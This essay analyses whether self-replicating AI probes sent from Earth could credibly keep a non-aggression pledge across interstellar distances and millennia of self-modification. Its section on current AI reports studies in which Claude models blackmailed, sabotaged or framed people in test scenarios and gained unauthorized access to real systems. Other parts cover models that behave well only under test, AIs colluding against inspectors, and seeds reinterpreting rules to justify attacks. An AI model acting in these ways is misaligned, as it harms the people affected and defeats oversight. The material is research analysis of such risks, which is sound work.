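Suppose a listener thinks that a newly discovered civilization is as likely to be peaceful as hostile. A peaceful civilization always broadcasts a pledge, and a hostile one makes the same broadcast with probability $q$. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the sender is peaceful, given the broadcast, is

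$$P(\text{peaceful}\mid\text{pledge}) = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5q} = \frac{1}{1+q}$$

To be 90% confident, the listener needs $q$ to be at most 1/9. A listener who starts out more suspicious needs much better evidence.

| Chance that a hostile sender makes the same broadcast ($q$) | Belief in peace, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 1/2 | 67% | 18% |
| 1/9 | 90% | 50% |
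| 1/81 | 99% | 90% |

A radio message takes few resources to send, and a hostile civilization would benefit if others trusted it, so $q$ is probably close to 1 for a broadcast with no other evidence behind it. In that case, the listener learns almost nothing from the message.

But the listener may not need 90% confidence. In the earlier example of a Hobbesian trap, a colony did better by keeping the peace whenever the risk of attack was below 40%. If hostile senders always attack and peaceful ones never do, 60% confidence is enough, and $q$ can be as high as two thirds.

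Broadcasting a pledge can also make listeners trust the sender less. The formula assumes that all peaceful civilizations announce themselves, but the dark forest argument gives them a reason to hide. Suppose only 5% of peaceful civilizations broadcast a pledge, while 20% of hostile ones do so to lure others into replying. Hearing a pledge then lowers the listener's confidence that the sender is peaceful from 50% to 20%.

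Sending several kinds of evidence helps only if a liar would find them hard to fake for different reasons. If hostile civilizations fake each of three signals half the time, and decide on each independently, receiving all three would raise the listener's confidence in the pledge to 89%. But a civilization that is prepared to fake one signal may well fake all three, and in the worst case the listener's confidence stays at 67%, the same as after one signal.

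### Restraint that a hostile civilization would find costly

Political scientists have studied how peaceful states can prove that their aims are peaceful. Kydd (2000), in *Overcoming Mistrust*, argued that small cooperative gestures can build the trust needed for larger ones. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe a related model of Kydd's, in which two states don't know each other's aims. A peaceful state gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it exploits the other's cooperation. For a hostile state, these two payoffs are swapped. Either kind of state loses 1 if the other exploits it and gets nothing if neither cooperates.

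The states play this game twice, first for low stakes and then for high ones. If the first stakes are too low, a hostile state cooperates at first so that it can betray the other later. If they are too high, a peaceful state does not dare to cooperate. Let $t$ be each side's initial estimate of the chance that the other is peaceful, and $\alpha$ the first stakes as a share of the second. With these payoffs and $t$ below one half, the first round separates peaceful states from hostile ones when

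$$2t \le \alpha \le \frac{2t}{1-2t}$$

At 10% trust, the first round must be worth between 20% and 25% of the second. A seed that gives up one disputed star while most of a galaxy is still unclaimed has therefore risked far too little to prove anything. Kydd concludes that peaceful states can always find suitable stakes, however mistrustful they are, but at 1% trust the range is only from 2% to 2.04%. Two civilizations would be unlikely to set stakes within that range if each barely knew what the other values.

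Yoder and Haynes tested the model in a laboratory. Medium stakes worked best, as the model predicts, but people cooperated much less often and low initial trust did more damage than it predicts. AIs might follow the model more closely, but they would know less about each other's payoffs than the participants did.

Peaceful aims may also be harder to prove than a willingness to fight. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, gives three reasons. A rising power may behave well only until it is strong enough to do otherwise. Signaling peaceful aims usually makes an honest sender less safe too, so honest senders hesitate to do it. And observers often cannot tell which of the sender's interests explains its restraint. All three reasons apply to a seed, and distance adds further problems.

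| Signal | How a hostile sender could fake it | What the delay could hide | Could an alien understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping at a border | Wait there until it is stronger | An advance that has resumed | Probably, if the border is obvious |
| Leaving a buffer of unclaimed stars | Choose stars it does not want, or hide probes there | Probes sent in since | Partly, but the gap might look accidental |
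| Limiting weapons | Hide some of them | Weapons built since | Only if it recognizes the weapons |
| Exposing valuable assets | Keep hidden backups | Assets moved to safety | Probably, if it can see what the sender depends on |
| Keeping a long peaceful record | Wait | A recent change of policy | Yes, if it has watched for long enough |
| Building a successor AI together | Keep forces outside the AI's control | Later tampering | Hardly, because the work needs a shared language |

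A civilization can easily see a colony stop at a border without exchanging messages, which matters if Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis are right that two civilizations could not understand each other's messages. But both sides have to recognize the same border. Goldstein points out that people limit their wars by using obvious landmarks, such as rivers or the difference between soldiers and civilians, and that an AI may have no civilians or cities. Aliens could share even fewer landmarks with a colony. Geometry might be enough to set a border, since both sides can work out where their fronts will meet.

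A buffer of unclaimed stars protects both sides even if neither believes the other. If the buffer is 100 light-years wide, a defender could get up to 11 years' warning of a projectile traveling at 90% of the speed of light, compared with 13 months if it is ten light-years wide. Leaving the buffer unclaimed is still weak evidence of good intentions if it contains nothing the sender wants. Leaving desirable stars unclaimed would be stronger evidence, but those stars would also tempt third parties to settle.

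Limits on weapons are useful only if building new weapons takes longer than news of them takes to arrive. A neighbour ten light-years away sees an arsenal as it was ten years ago, which may be recent enough if a large launcher takes a century to build. News from Andromeda is 2.5 million years old, so even evidence of complete disarmament there would not show whether it is armed now. A colony that fears berserkers also has to keep defensive lasers, which can burn a neighbour's planet.

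Leaving assets exposed to attack may be the easiest signal for a stranger to read. A civilization that plans a war has reason to scatter its people and industry first, so one that still depends on fragile collectors around a few stars is probably not expecting to fight soon. This signal can also save the sender resources, because collectors are more efficient than scattered habitats. However, the sender cannot expose its assets to one neighbour alone. They are also exposed to any hostile civilization it has not found.

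A long record of peace is weaker evidence about machines than about humans, because a patient machine can delay an attack for centuries. A hostile seed that values a prize only 0.001% less for each year of delay would lose about 1% of the prize's value by pretending to be peaceful for 1,000 years. The record may also be incomplete. Dam notes that an attack leaves detectable traces but that others may not have noticed them. The most informative periods are those when the civilization could easily have conquered a weaker neighbour and did not, because weakness cannot explain its restraint then.

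Building a successor AI together would bind the sender most directly. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, suggests that future AIs could make credible commitments by sending out agents that have to follow instructions others can audit. Two colonies could go further by designing such an agent together and giving it control of their border defences. Each would have to let the other inspect the hardware and check for weapons that the agent didn't control. This might suit sister colonies with the same engineering tradition. Strangers would first have to exchange enough technical knowledge to build a computer together, and a hostile side could exploit that exchange.

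Building trust in stages would take a long time. A hundred round-trip exchanges across ten light-years take 2,000 years, and either side might change completely during a single exchange between the Milky Way and Andromeda.

A very powerful civilization may be easier to believe because it has less reason to lie. Yoder notes that a sender tries to reassure others only if they could otherwise protect themselves in ways that would hurt the sender. He adds that the greediest states in models of reassurance reveal or even exaggerate their aims to get a better deal, although this can provoke harmful opposition. A civilization that could already take everything its neighbour has would gain little from deception, unless the neighbour could still scatter its habitats if it became suspicious. Persuading the neighbour to keep its people in one place could then save the attacker an enormous number of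 projectiles.

### Rivals who can inspect before launch

Rival states or companies on Earth could get much better evidence, because they could examine each other's seeds before launch, and they might need it sooner. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's two causes of war to states racing to build superintelligence, and argues that inability to commit, in particular, creates a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them succeeds. A state about to launch seeds could cause a similar fear, and its rivals might attack before the launch because they could not undo it afterward.

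A jointly run launch site could serve the same purpose as Tennenholtz's shared computer. It would launch each side's seeds only if both sides had built them to the same design, with the same pledge. Each side could keep its own copy of the design and watch every seed from inspection to launch, so that nobody could swap it for another.

Random selection would make tampering risky. Suppose one side builds 20 seeds and secretly alters one. Inspectors pick one seed at random for launch and take the other 19 apart. The altered seed is launched one time in 20. Otherwise, the inspectors have a chance to find it. Building 19 extra seeds is practical for Armstrong and Sandberg's 35-tonne probes but hardly for Freitas's, which weigh more than 10 million tonnes each.

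Taking seeds apart does not reveal a flaw that all of them share and nobody recognizes. Testing the AI helps only up to a point because, as Duclaux and colleagues observe, a program that can tell tests from real situations can behave well on every test and differently elsewhere. The inspectors might also use AIs to examine the seeds, but the main risk raised in the paper is that AIs which understand each other well could cooperate against the people relying on them. Rivals could reduce this risk by using AIs that know little about the one they are examining, but those AIs might also miss more.

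Inspectors would have to look for secret launches as well. Accelerating a 35-tonne seed to half the speed of light at 1 g takes several times as much power as humanity now uses, so the launcher would be hard to hide. Accelerating Ivliev's 10-kilogram probe to 1% of the speed of light takes only as much energy as a large power station produces in about half a day, so a cheat could launch one without anyone noticing. But the probe would take 50 times as long as the seed to reach another star, and would probably find colonies from the inspected launches already there.

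## Whether the pledge survives thousands of years of copying and self-modification

Inspecting a seed before it leaves can show what it is like at launch, but by the time its descendants meet anyone, their pledge of non-aggression may have passed through thousands of copies and redesigns. The pledge could fail within a single line of descent in at least five ways, and comparing a seed's code with the original would expose only some of them.

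| What goes wrong | Example | Would comparing the code expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying error | Radiation flips a bit in the rule against attacking | Yes |
| Deliberate self-modification | The AI redesigns itself and leaves the rule out | Yes, unless the AI also controls the comparison |
| Reinterpretation | The AI decides that its neighbours are not a civilization | No |
| Flaw from the start | The rule never covered weapons built by the inhabitants | No, because the original has the same flaw |
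| Capture by an outsider | A stranger rewrites the seed and sends it on | Only if the stranger left the checker alone |

### Random errors and broken checkers

Random copying errors are the easiest of these to prevent. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars. If the number of seeds doubles in each generation, settling them takes about 37 doublings and $10^{11}$ copies. Each seed can carry a *checksum*, a short number calculated from its whole program, and recalculate it after every copy. The chance that a random error leaves a 256-bit checksum unchanged is

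$$2^{-256} \approx 10^{-77}$$

Even if all $10^{11}$ copies contained an error, the expected number that slipped through would be only $10^{-66}$.

A checksum reveals damage but does not repair it. To repair it, the seed can carry several copies of its program and set each bit to the value that most copies share. Suppose radiation flips one bit in a million in each copy between repairs, and the program is $10^{13}$ bits long, a little over a terabyte. With three copies, the majority would be wrong for about 30 bits. With seven, the chance of any wrong bit is about 1 in 3 billion, as long as no single accident ruins several copies at once. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben propose using error-correcting codes to stop self-replicating machines on the Moon from evolving.

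All this depends on the checker, which the seed also has to copy. Suppose each new seed has a probability $f$ of leaving with a faulty checker that nobody notices, and its descendants inherit the fault. The chance that a colony $g$ generations from home has a faulty checker is then

$$1-(1-f)^g \approx gf$$

If $f$ is one in a billion, about 4,000 of $10^{11}$ colonies have faulty checkers after 37 generations. But seeds that travel only ten light-years at a time need up to 10,000 generations to cross the galaxy. After 10,000 generations, one colony in 100,000 has a faulty checker, or a million in every $10^{11}$.

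A faulty checker does no harm until it misses an error, but selection can then spread that error. Suppose a mutant loses the pledge along with the machinery that enforces it, and the freed resources let it leave 1% more successors per generation. Over 37 generations, its descendants' share of all colonies would grow by less than half. Over about 2,500 generations, given enough empty stars, their share would grow from one colony in $10^{11}$ to about half of all colonies. Long jumps are therefore safer than short ones, because they cover the same distance in fewer generations. Colonies can also compare a new seed's checker with those of several other lineages, because comparing it only with its parent's would miss any faults it inherited.

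### Limits on replication

Makers could also limit the number of generations. Human cells stop dividing after about 50 divisions, because each division shortens the telomeres, the protective ends of their chromosomes. *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) examines a similar limit for replicators. Each machine's memory would end in a tail of blank memory cells, as Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* explains. The copier starts one cell further along each time, so each generation has one fewer blank cell.

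Once the tail runs out, further copying cuts into the instructions. The makers would therefore want to store the engine plans next to the tail and the pledge at the far end, so that a lineage that overran its limit would lose the ability to travel before it lost the pledge.

A good limit is hard to choose. A tail of 37 cells is enough for $10^{11}$ colonies if every seed leaves two successors, but with ten-light-year jumps it stops the settlers 370 light-years from home. A tail of 10,000 cells lets them cross the galaxy, but it also allows $2^{10{,}000}$ copies, which is effectively no limit. The makers would have to cap the number of offspring per seed as well. Even a small number of offspring adds up quickly. In Ellery and Eiben's plan for the Moon, two per machine over 13 generations produce about 2 million machines.

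Ellery warns that counters are vulnerable to the machine equivalent of cancer. Most cancer cells escape the limit on cell division by using an enzyme that rebuilds their telomeres, and a seed that lost its counter would likewise outbreed the others. Machines do have one advantage over cells, which, on one theory Ellery discusses, evolved to multiply by default. Engineers can build a machine that replicates only when something permits it.

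Ellery and Eiben also propose stopping runaway machines on the Moon by withholding scarce supplies, such as salt from Earth. This would not work for an interstellar seed, which gets all its materials by mining, and Ellery considers only the error-correcting codes suitable for such probes. None of these limits prevents aggression by itself, because a colony that can no longer reproduce can still attack others with a laser.

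### Whether a seed would choose to keep its pledge

An AI that can redesign itself could delete the pledge on purpose. Ellery and Eiben suggest preventing machines from learning at all by fixing the strengths of the connections in their neural networks in advance. They admit this is difficult even in simple machines because the circuits need some adjustment to make up for small manufacturing differences. The controller they describe has two artificial neurons and steers a small robot around obstacles, but a seed that has to run a star system will need to learn far more.

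The main reason to expect a learning seed to keep its pledge is that an agent judges any change to its goals by the goals it has now. Suppose a seed values the conquest of a neighbour at 800 and the avoidance of each attack at 1,000. It doesn't attack. It then considers deleting its dislike of attacking. Its altered self would conquer the neighbour, which the present seed scores as

$$800 - 1{,}000 = -200$$

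so it leaves its goals alone.

This works only if the seed counts attacks by its altered self. If it counts only the attacks it makes before the change, deleting its dislike of attacking scores 800, so the seed deletes it. The same loophole would let it build a successor without the pledge, which is another reason for the pledge to cover whatever a seed builds or becomes.

Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, agrees that agents pursuing goals have a strong incentive to preserve them, but thinks it would be very difficult in complex systems, especially chaotic ones. A seed designing a more capable successor would have to predict how a mind cleverer than its own will behave. Suppose it upgrades itself once a century for a million years, and each upgrade has a probability $e$ of losing the pledge. To keep the pledge with 99% probability, one lineage needs

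$$(1-e)^{10{,}000} \ge 0.99, \qquad \text{or} \qquad e \le 10^{-6}$$

If $10^{11}$ colonies do the same, $e$ has to be below $10^{-15}$ for the expected number of failures to be less than one. The rate of random copying errors can easily be kept that low, but nobody knows how to predict a superior mind's behavior that reliably.

Forethought suggests delaying expansion until technology is nearly mature, so that people know better which dangers a nightwatchman (the AI guardian on each probe) must prevent. The delay could also reduce the number of times a probe redesigns itself, because less would be left to invent.

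Some agents may want their goals to change. Tomasik's definition of goal preservation makes a possible exception for changes that an agent approves of under its current goals. A seed that cares about suffering as well as peace might approve of dropping the pledge if it discovers a neighbour running minds in agony. The goal-preservation argument applies to the seed's goals as a whole, so it gives little reason to expect a pledge to survive if it conflicts with the rest of them. A seed might also give up the pledge in a bargain that advanced its other goals enough.

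### Locking values in

The most detailed case that values could last is *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do any mental work that people can) would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of values for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. Human institutions drift partly because their founders die and can't be asked what they meant. An institution run by AIs could store the minds it trusts as data, protect them with error correction, and start a new copy whenever a question arose.

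Each seed could use this method by carrying a referee, a stored copy of the AI that its makers tested before launch. Suppose that after 5,000 years a colony wants to divert comets that may belong to a neighbour. It wakes the referee, explains the plan, and goes ahead only if the referee agrees that the plan is not an attack. The colony then shuts the referee down before it can learn anything that might change its mind about the pledge.

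But the colony controls what the referee hears. It would have to describe 5,000 years of new technology to a mind that has seen none of it, and a slanted description could get the answer the colony wants. Letting the referee investigate for itself would help, but the referee would then learn and change, as the colony's AI did.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention the extreme safeguard of preventing all reasoning that could plausibly lead to value drift, which would also halt progress in philosophy. Even this might not be enough. Because of a weakness in how it reasons, the seed could be persuaded by an argument whose conclusion its makers would have rejected, and still believe that it was following its original values. A filter against such arguments would have to identify flaws in arguments that the seed itself finds convincing.

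The strongest conclusion of the lock-in argument assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution together and give it the means to defend itself against outside threats. A young colony has no such protection. If a war or a shortage destroys the institution that oversees its pledge, the nearest replacement may be ten light-years away. The argument therefore supports a pledge better in a large, secure colony than in a newly founded one.

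### When the code stays the same and its meaning changes

Forethought hopes that formally verified software will make nightwatchmen reliable enough. *Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. For the pledge, the program might test every planned act $x$ and block those it classifies as attacks. Let $a(x)$ be 1 if the program classifies the act as an attack and 0 if it doesn't. Let $A(x)$ be 1 if the act really is an attack, in the sense the makers intended. Then

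$$\text{proved: } a(x) = 0 \text{ for every act} \qquad\qquad \text{wanted: } A(x) = 0 \text{ for every act}$$

The proof says nothing about acts for which $a(x)$ is 0 and $A(x)$ is 1.

Suppose the seed's program recognizes a civilization by its radio traffic, waste heat and moving machines. Forty thousand years later, a neighbouring civilization has moved into cold, silent computers inside its comets. The program classifies the comets as uninhabited, and the colony mines them, killing the inhabitants. This happens even though nobody has altered the code, the checksum is correct and the proof still holds.

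A change in the colony's AI can have the same effect even if the neighbours don't change. The program may rely on a signal inside the AI that used to mean "inhabited". After an upgrade that reorganizes how the AI represents the world, that signal may respond only to living things made of cells. A colony that wants the comets may also search, deliberately or not, for descriptions of its plans that the program lets through.

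Makers can reduce the problem by writing rules in physical terms. A rule might say that the colony may never shine more than a certain number of watts per square metre on anything more than a light-year away. This protects neighbours whatever they have turned into, because watts and distances do not depend on anyone's idea of a person. But each such rule covers only one kind of harm. A limit on beams does not stop projectiles, malicious code or the theft of comets, and a list of physical rules covers only the weapons that the makers thought of.

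### One shared flaw or many different ones

A design flaw is harder to catch than a copying error, because error correction preserves it. Testing before launch can find common flaws but not very rare ones. After $n$ independent tests without a failure, the makers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. To show that fewer than 1 colony in $10^{15}$ would fail, which is roughly the standard Forethought's nightwatchmen have to meet, they would need about $3\times10^{15}$ tests under realistic conditions, all passed.

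Forethought says one of the main drawbacks of its proposal is that identical nightwatchmen could share a flaw. It suggests using very different designs to enforce the same policy, but notes that more designs make it more likely that at least one is flawed. If each design had an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw, for example, the chance that at least one of two designs had such a flaw would be about 2%.

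| Arrangement | Chance that some colonies are unsafe | Chance that all are |
|---|---|---|
| One design everywhere | 1% | 1% |
| Ten designs, each in a tenth of the colonies | 9.6% | $10^{-20}$ |
| Three designs on every seed, with decisions by majority | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The choice between one design and ten depends on how much harm a single bad colony can do. If it could destroy the universe, for example by setting off vacuum decay, ten designs are nearly ten times as dangerous as one. If it could only attack its neighbours, and they can defend themselves, ten designs are better, because most colonies would still be sound. A non-aggression pledge is mostly meant to prevent attacks on neighbours, so its makers have more reason to vary their designs than the makers of a nightwatchman do.

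Putting three guardian designs on every seed looks best, but the 0.03% figure depends heavily on the designs being independent. Teams that share textbooks, tools and a definition of "attack" will tend to make the same mistakes. If the definition is flawed, all three guardians will give the same wrong answer.

### Captured seeds

A lone seed in an unfamiliar system is easy to capture. An older civilization there could disable it before it could destroy itself, then read its memory, change its aims and let it carry on. The seed might then settle, report home and behave normally for centuries. The captor would also have any secret keys that sister colonies use to recognize one another, so it could disguise its first attack as a trusted message.

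Colonies can limit the damage by giving each seed its own key and accepting no code even from relatives. But then they could not send each other corrections, which Forethought's nightwatchmen need when someone discovers a new danger. A compromise is to install an update only if several colonies approve it. If each of ten colonies has a 1% chance of being in enemy hands, and an update needs seven approvals, the chance that the enemy controls enough of them is

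$$\binom{10}{7}\times 0.01^7 \approx 10^{-12}$$

This is reassuring if captures are isolated. But an enemy that can capture one seed can probably capture the next, so the real chance could be much closer to 1% than to one in a trillion.

Ellery and Eiben would let their lunar machines receive messages but not send any to each other, so that the machines cannot pool their computing power. The same rule would keep a captured seed from infecting related seeds by radio, but it would also prevent peaceful seeds from telling each other about the pledge.

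### What developers can instil in AI today

Nobody has tested whether an AI can keep a pledge for thousands of years, but developers have studied whether good behaviour carries over to situations that training did not cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on older versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI. In each test, Claude has a goal in a fictional scenario and can advance that goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

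Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar cases in which the AI resisted the temptation reduced its rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more such examples it fell to about 1%. Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement with one twenty-eighth as much text by using conversations in which a human faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The model trained this way also did better on a broader audit. Makers should therefore probably teach a seed why it should not attack, as well as training it to refuse.

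In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The benefits of the constitution documents also lasted through later training aimed at harmless behaviour. This is encouraging for a pledge, but a seed would have to keep its pledge through thousands of changes, many of them made for unrelated purposes.

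One smaller result is more worrying for long voyages. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model was partly departing from the character it learned in safety training and falling back on pretraining text about AIs in general. After 10,000 years, a colony's AI may have changed its name, language and hardware many times, and may not identify itself as the party that made the pledge.

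Other evidence from Anthropic is also mixed. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for the company's staff, evhub (2025) considers most current models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. The company blames its own operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The same two failings in the models could lead a colony that wanted its neighbour's comets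 to decide that nobody lived there.

A model's thinking is also becoming harder to follow. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people learn less by reading what it writes. The team is therefore working on ways to monitor the activity inside the network. The makers of a seed could use such methods only until launch.

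## Conflict among colonies descended from Earth

The first unfamiliar civilization a colony meets will probably also be descended from Earth. By then, the two could have less in common than any two nations have today. Even if most colonies keep their non-aggression pledge through thousands of years of copying, they may stop trusting each other to keep it.

Torres, a philosopher who studies human extinction, gave the best-known argument that colonizing space would lead to war in the journal *Futures* in 2018. A shorter version, *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space*, appeared in *Nautilus* the same year. Torres and the critics below discuss space settlement in general, and this section applies their arguments to a non-aggression pledge.

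### Torres's argument

1. Colonies diverge. Different planets and habitats favour different bodies, and settlers also redesign their own bodies and brains. Their languages, religions and politics drift apart too.
2. Divergence destroys trust. Colonists can't read each other's intentions. They may even doubt that the others are conscious, and so whether hurting them is wrong.
3. Distrust creates a security dilemma, since each colony's defences alarm its neighbours.
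4. On Earth, governments break this cycle with police and courts. No government could do so across interstellar distances.
5. Deterrence can't replace a government. With billions of possible attackers, a victim may not know whom to punish, and defences have often lagged behind new weapons.
6. Colonies therefore end up in a Hobbesian trap, and one may strike first out of fear alone.

Torres illustrates the fourth step with Gliese 581, a star about 20 light-years away. A ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80 years to get there, and news of its arrival would take another 20 to come back. Delays this long would make policing from Earth useless, since even police who arrive three weeks after a robbery are too late to help.

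Some colonies might attack for reasons other than fear. Torres imagines one that comes to believe it should end all suffering by killing every creature that can suffer. Torres doesn't consider aliens in this argument, and concludes that humanity should delay colonizing space for as long as possible.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney reaches a similar conclusion in his book *Dark Skies* (2020). According to Crawford's *Brightening the Skies* (2022), Deudney approves of using satellites to monitor arms control and pollution, but he opposes settlement because he doesn't expect political restraints to keep up with the powers that settlers would gain. Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?* lists six dangers he expects: more violent wars, asteroids turned into weapons, looser limits on dangerous technology, tyranny, descendants who are alien to each other, and new dangers that nobody has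 foreseen. According to The Space Review, he rates war between worlds or species as catastrophic.

Deudney also worries about freedom on Earth. A world government with no outside enemies would need few weapons. Once independent colonies exist, it becomes one government among many, and fear of the others could make it repressive. If he is right, a non-aggression pledge from the colonies would protect people on Earth from their own government as well as from the colonies, provided that government believed the pledge.

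### Whether colonies could share a government

Crawford thinks a federal government could keep the peace throughout the Solar System. A message takes at most about 20 minutes to reach Mars and 5 hours to reach Pluto, while a letter from New Hampshire to Georgia in 1787 might have taken weeks. The United States could govern itself despite such delays, so distance is no obstacle to governing the planets.

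The history of empires on Earth counts against a single government ruling several stars. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, cites a study by Kevin Kohler of the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires. Kohler puts the limit of an empire's reach at about three months for a message to arrive and six months for an army. A message to Proxima Centauri takes over four years, and within Kohler's limit even an army moving at nearly the speed of light could police only about half a light-year in each direction.

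Cirkovic (2018), replying to Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, is more hopeful. He compares delays of years or decades to those of ancient empires, especially if people live much longer. But Kohler's figures suggest that those empires faced delays of only months, and longer lives don't help in an emergency. Suppose a colony's enemy and its government are each ten light-years away, and the enemy launches a projectile at 90% of the speed of light. Even if the colony calls for help as soon as it sees the launch, the call reaches the government nearly nine years after the projectile hits.

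Torres is therefore probably right that no central government could protect colonies around different stars. This matters less if each colony carries its own restraint, whether a pledge or a nightwatchman, because both can work without orders from a central government. Crawford's plan for the Solar System is similar in that every new colony would belong to the federation from its founding, as 37 American states did when they joined the first 13 under an existing constitution.

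### Whether separation leads to war

In *Thomas Hobbes in Space*, the philosopher John Danaher (2018) restates Torres's argument that keeping the peace in space requires a common authority and that nobody can build one, so humanity can't colonize space without the possibility of a catastrophic war. Danaher points out that this conclusion is modest, because a war that nobody can rule out may still be very unlikely. Torres sometimes seems to claim more than this.

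The first premise is doubtful even on Earth, where states are often at peace despite having no common government. Some scholars credit democracy or trade for this. Torres replies that colonies might not be democracies and might not trade with each other. This is a fair reply to anyone who relies on those two causes, but it doesn't rule out other ways to keep the peace, such as a non-aggression pledge.

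Danaher accepts that colonies may become very different, but expects this to make war less likely. Hobbes attributed violence to competition for scarce things, fear, and the wish for a fearsome reputation. Colonies that share no resources and rarely communicate have little to compete for and no one to impress. Danaher questions why he should care what his neighbours 200 light-years away are doing.

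This is a good argument about thinly scattered colonies. At 200 light-years, a colony would also have up to 22 years' warning of a projectile moving at 90% of the speed of light. But self-replicating seeds fill the gaps between colonies, so a colony that began with no neighbours for 200 light-years could end up with one at the next star. It could fear a neighbour able to harm it even if the two shared no resources.

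Cirkovic argues that the urge to fight would disappear as well. Natural selection gave humans their aggression and attachment to territory, he says, and beings that no longer evolve biologically should lose these traits. He thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who expects other causes of war to dominate.

This reply has two problems. The security dilemma in Torres's third step doesn't require aggressive instincts. And Cirkovic himself argues that an AI whose goal is to build as many spaceships as possible would defeat one whose goal is to make paperclips, and would fill the universe with its values. This kind of selection also favours whoever expands fastest, whether or not they are peaceful.

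Cirkovic is more convincing about weapons. Torres's paper mentions weapons that could destroy whole galaxies. Cirkovic calculates that pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take about $6\times10^{50}$ joules, the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns. This would also take tens or hundreds of millions of years, giving the victims time to prepare.

Cirkovic expects defenders to have an overwhelming advantage in ordinary wars between star systems unless one side has far better technology, and he considers such a gap almost impossible between human factions. The analysis of lasers and projectiles above supports this view for mature galaxies but not for neighbouring stars. Colonies from Earth could also be very unequal, since a seed that has just landed may have a neighbour that has had industry for 1,000 years.

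Cirkovic's political objection is that if diversity leads to war, Torres's argument seems to justify suppressing it on Earth too. People on Earth will also redesign themselves and form new cultures, and they will live much closer to their enemies. Cirkovic blames history's worst atrocities on attempts to impose uniformity. Gottlieb similarly says that the risks of colonizing space should be compared with the risks of staying home. He takes war between very different descendants seriously, but notes that people will modify their bodies whether or not they leave Earth, and that distance might make this safer.

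Makers could write a pledge that restricts only attacks and lets colonies differ in everything else. Requiring all colonies to keep the same values and bodies might make their behaviour easier to predict, but would need the kind of control that Cirkovic fears.

Danaher also thinks that reasoning like Torres's could be dangerous. People who treat any faint possibility of disaster as a reason for drastic action are the most likely to attack a neighbour as a precaution. A seed that reasoned this way would endanger its neighbours unless its pledge prevented it from acting on such fears.

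### One reckless colony among millions

Distance doesn't protect colonies from a danger that spreads by itself and can't be stopped. Jordan Stone argued in 2025 that such dangers would probably doom any civilization that spreads between the stars. The more independent colonies there are, the more likely one is to set off a disaster for all of them, by accident or on purpose. Stone thinks the most likely motive for doing so on purpose would be to end enormous suffering.

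If each of $N$ colonies has an independent chance $p$ of doing this in a given century, the chance that at least one does is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^N$$

With $p$ at one in a million and a million colonies, this is about 63%.

Spreading out also keeps local disasters from killing everyone. A simple model in the discussion of Stone's essay includes both effects. Each colony has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everybody. Any surviving colony can resettle the others.

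| Number of colonies | Chance per century that everyone dies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 6 | 7 in a million |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | Over 99.99% |

In this model, six colonies are safest. The numbers are illustrative, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. As the number of colonies grows, additional backups soon add little protection, while the risk that one colony causes a disaster for all of them keeps rising. To keep that total risk to 1% over a million years with $10^{11}$ colonies, each colony's chance of causing such a disaster would have to be about $10^{-17}$ per century.

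The weak point is independence. The formula treats colonies like separate rolls of a die, but they all live under the same physics. If nothing can trigger vacuum decay, for example, then a billion reckless colonies are no more able to cause it than one. Let $h$ be the chance that such a disaster is possible at all, and $p$ each colony's chance of causing it if it is. Then

$$P = h\left[1-(1-p)^N\right]$$

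and $P$ can never exceed $h$. In a 2026 sequel, Stone puts the chance that these dangers are real and could destroy a galactic civilization at between 20% and 70%, depending on the day. With a million colonies and $p$ at one in a million, the risk is then between 13% and 44%. This is still terrible, but the near certainty in Stone's original argument holds only if the dangers are real.

Colonies may also behave alike. Suppose they all run the same AI, with a one-in-a-million chance of a flaw that would lead every copy to cause the disaster. The total risk across a million colonies is then one in a million, rather than the 63% it would be if each colony had an independent one-in-a-million risk. Stone acknowledges that if the same program ran every star system, the chance of disaster would be close to either 0 or 1. In the sequel, he says one of the best reasons to be less alarmed is that advanced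 civilizations may converge on similar values.

A small risk approaches certainty over time if it stays the same every century, but people might learn to reduce it. If the risk halved every century, the expected number of disasters over all future time would be twice the number expected in the first century. For a million colonies that each had a one-in-a-billion risk in the first century, the total risk would be about 0.2%.

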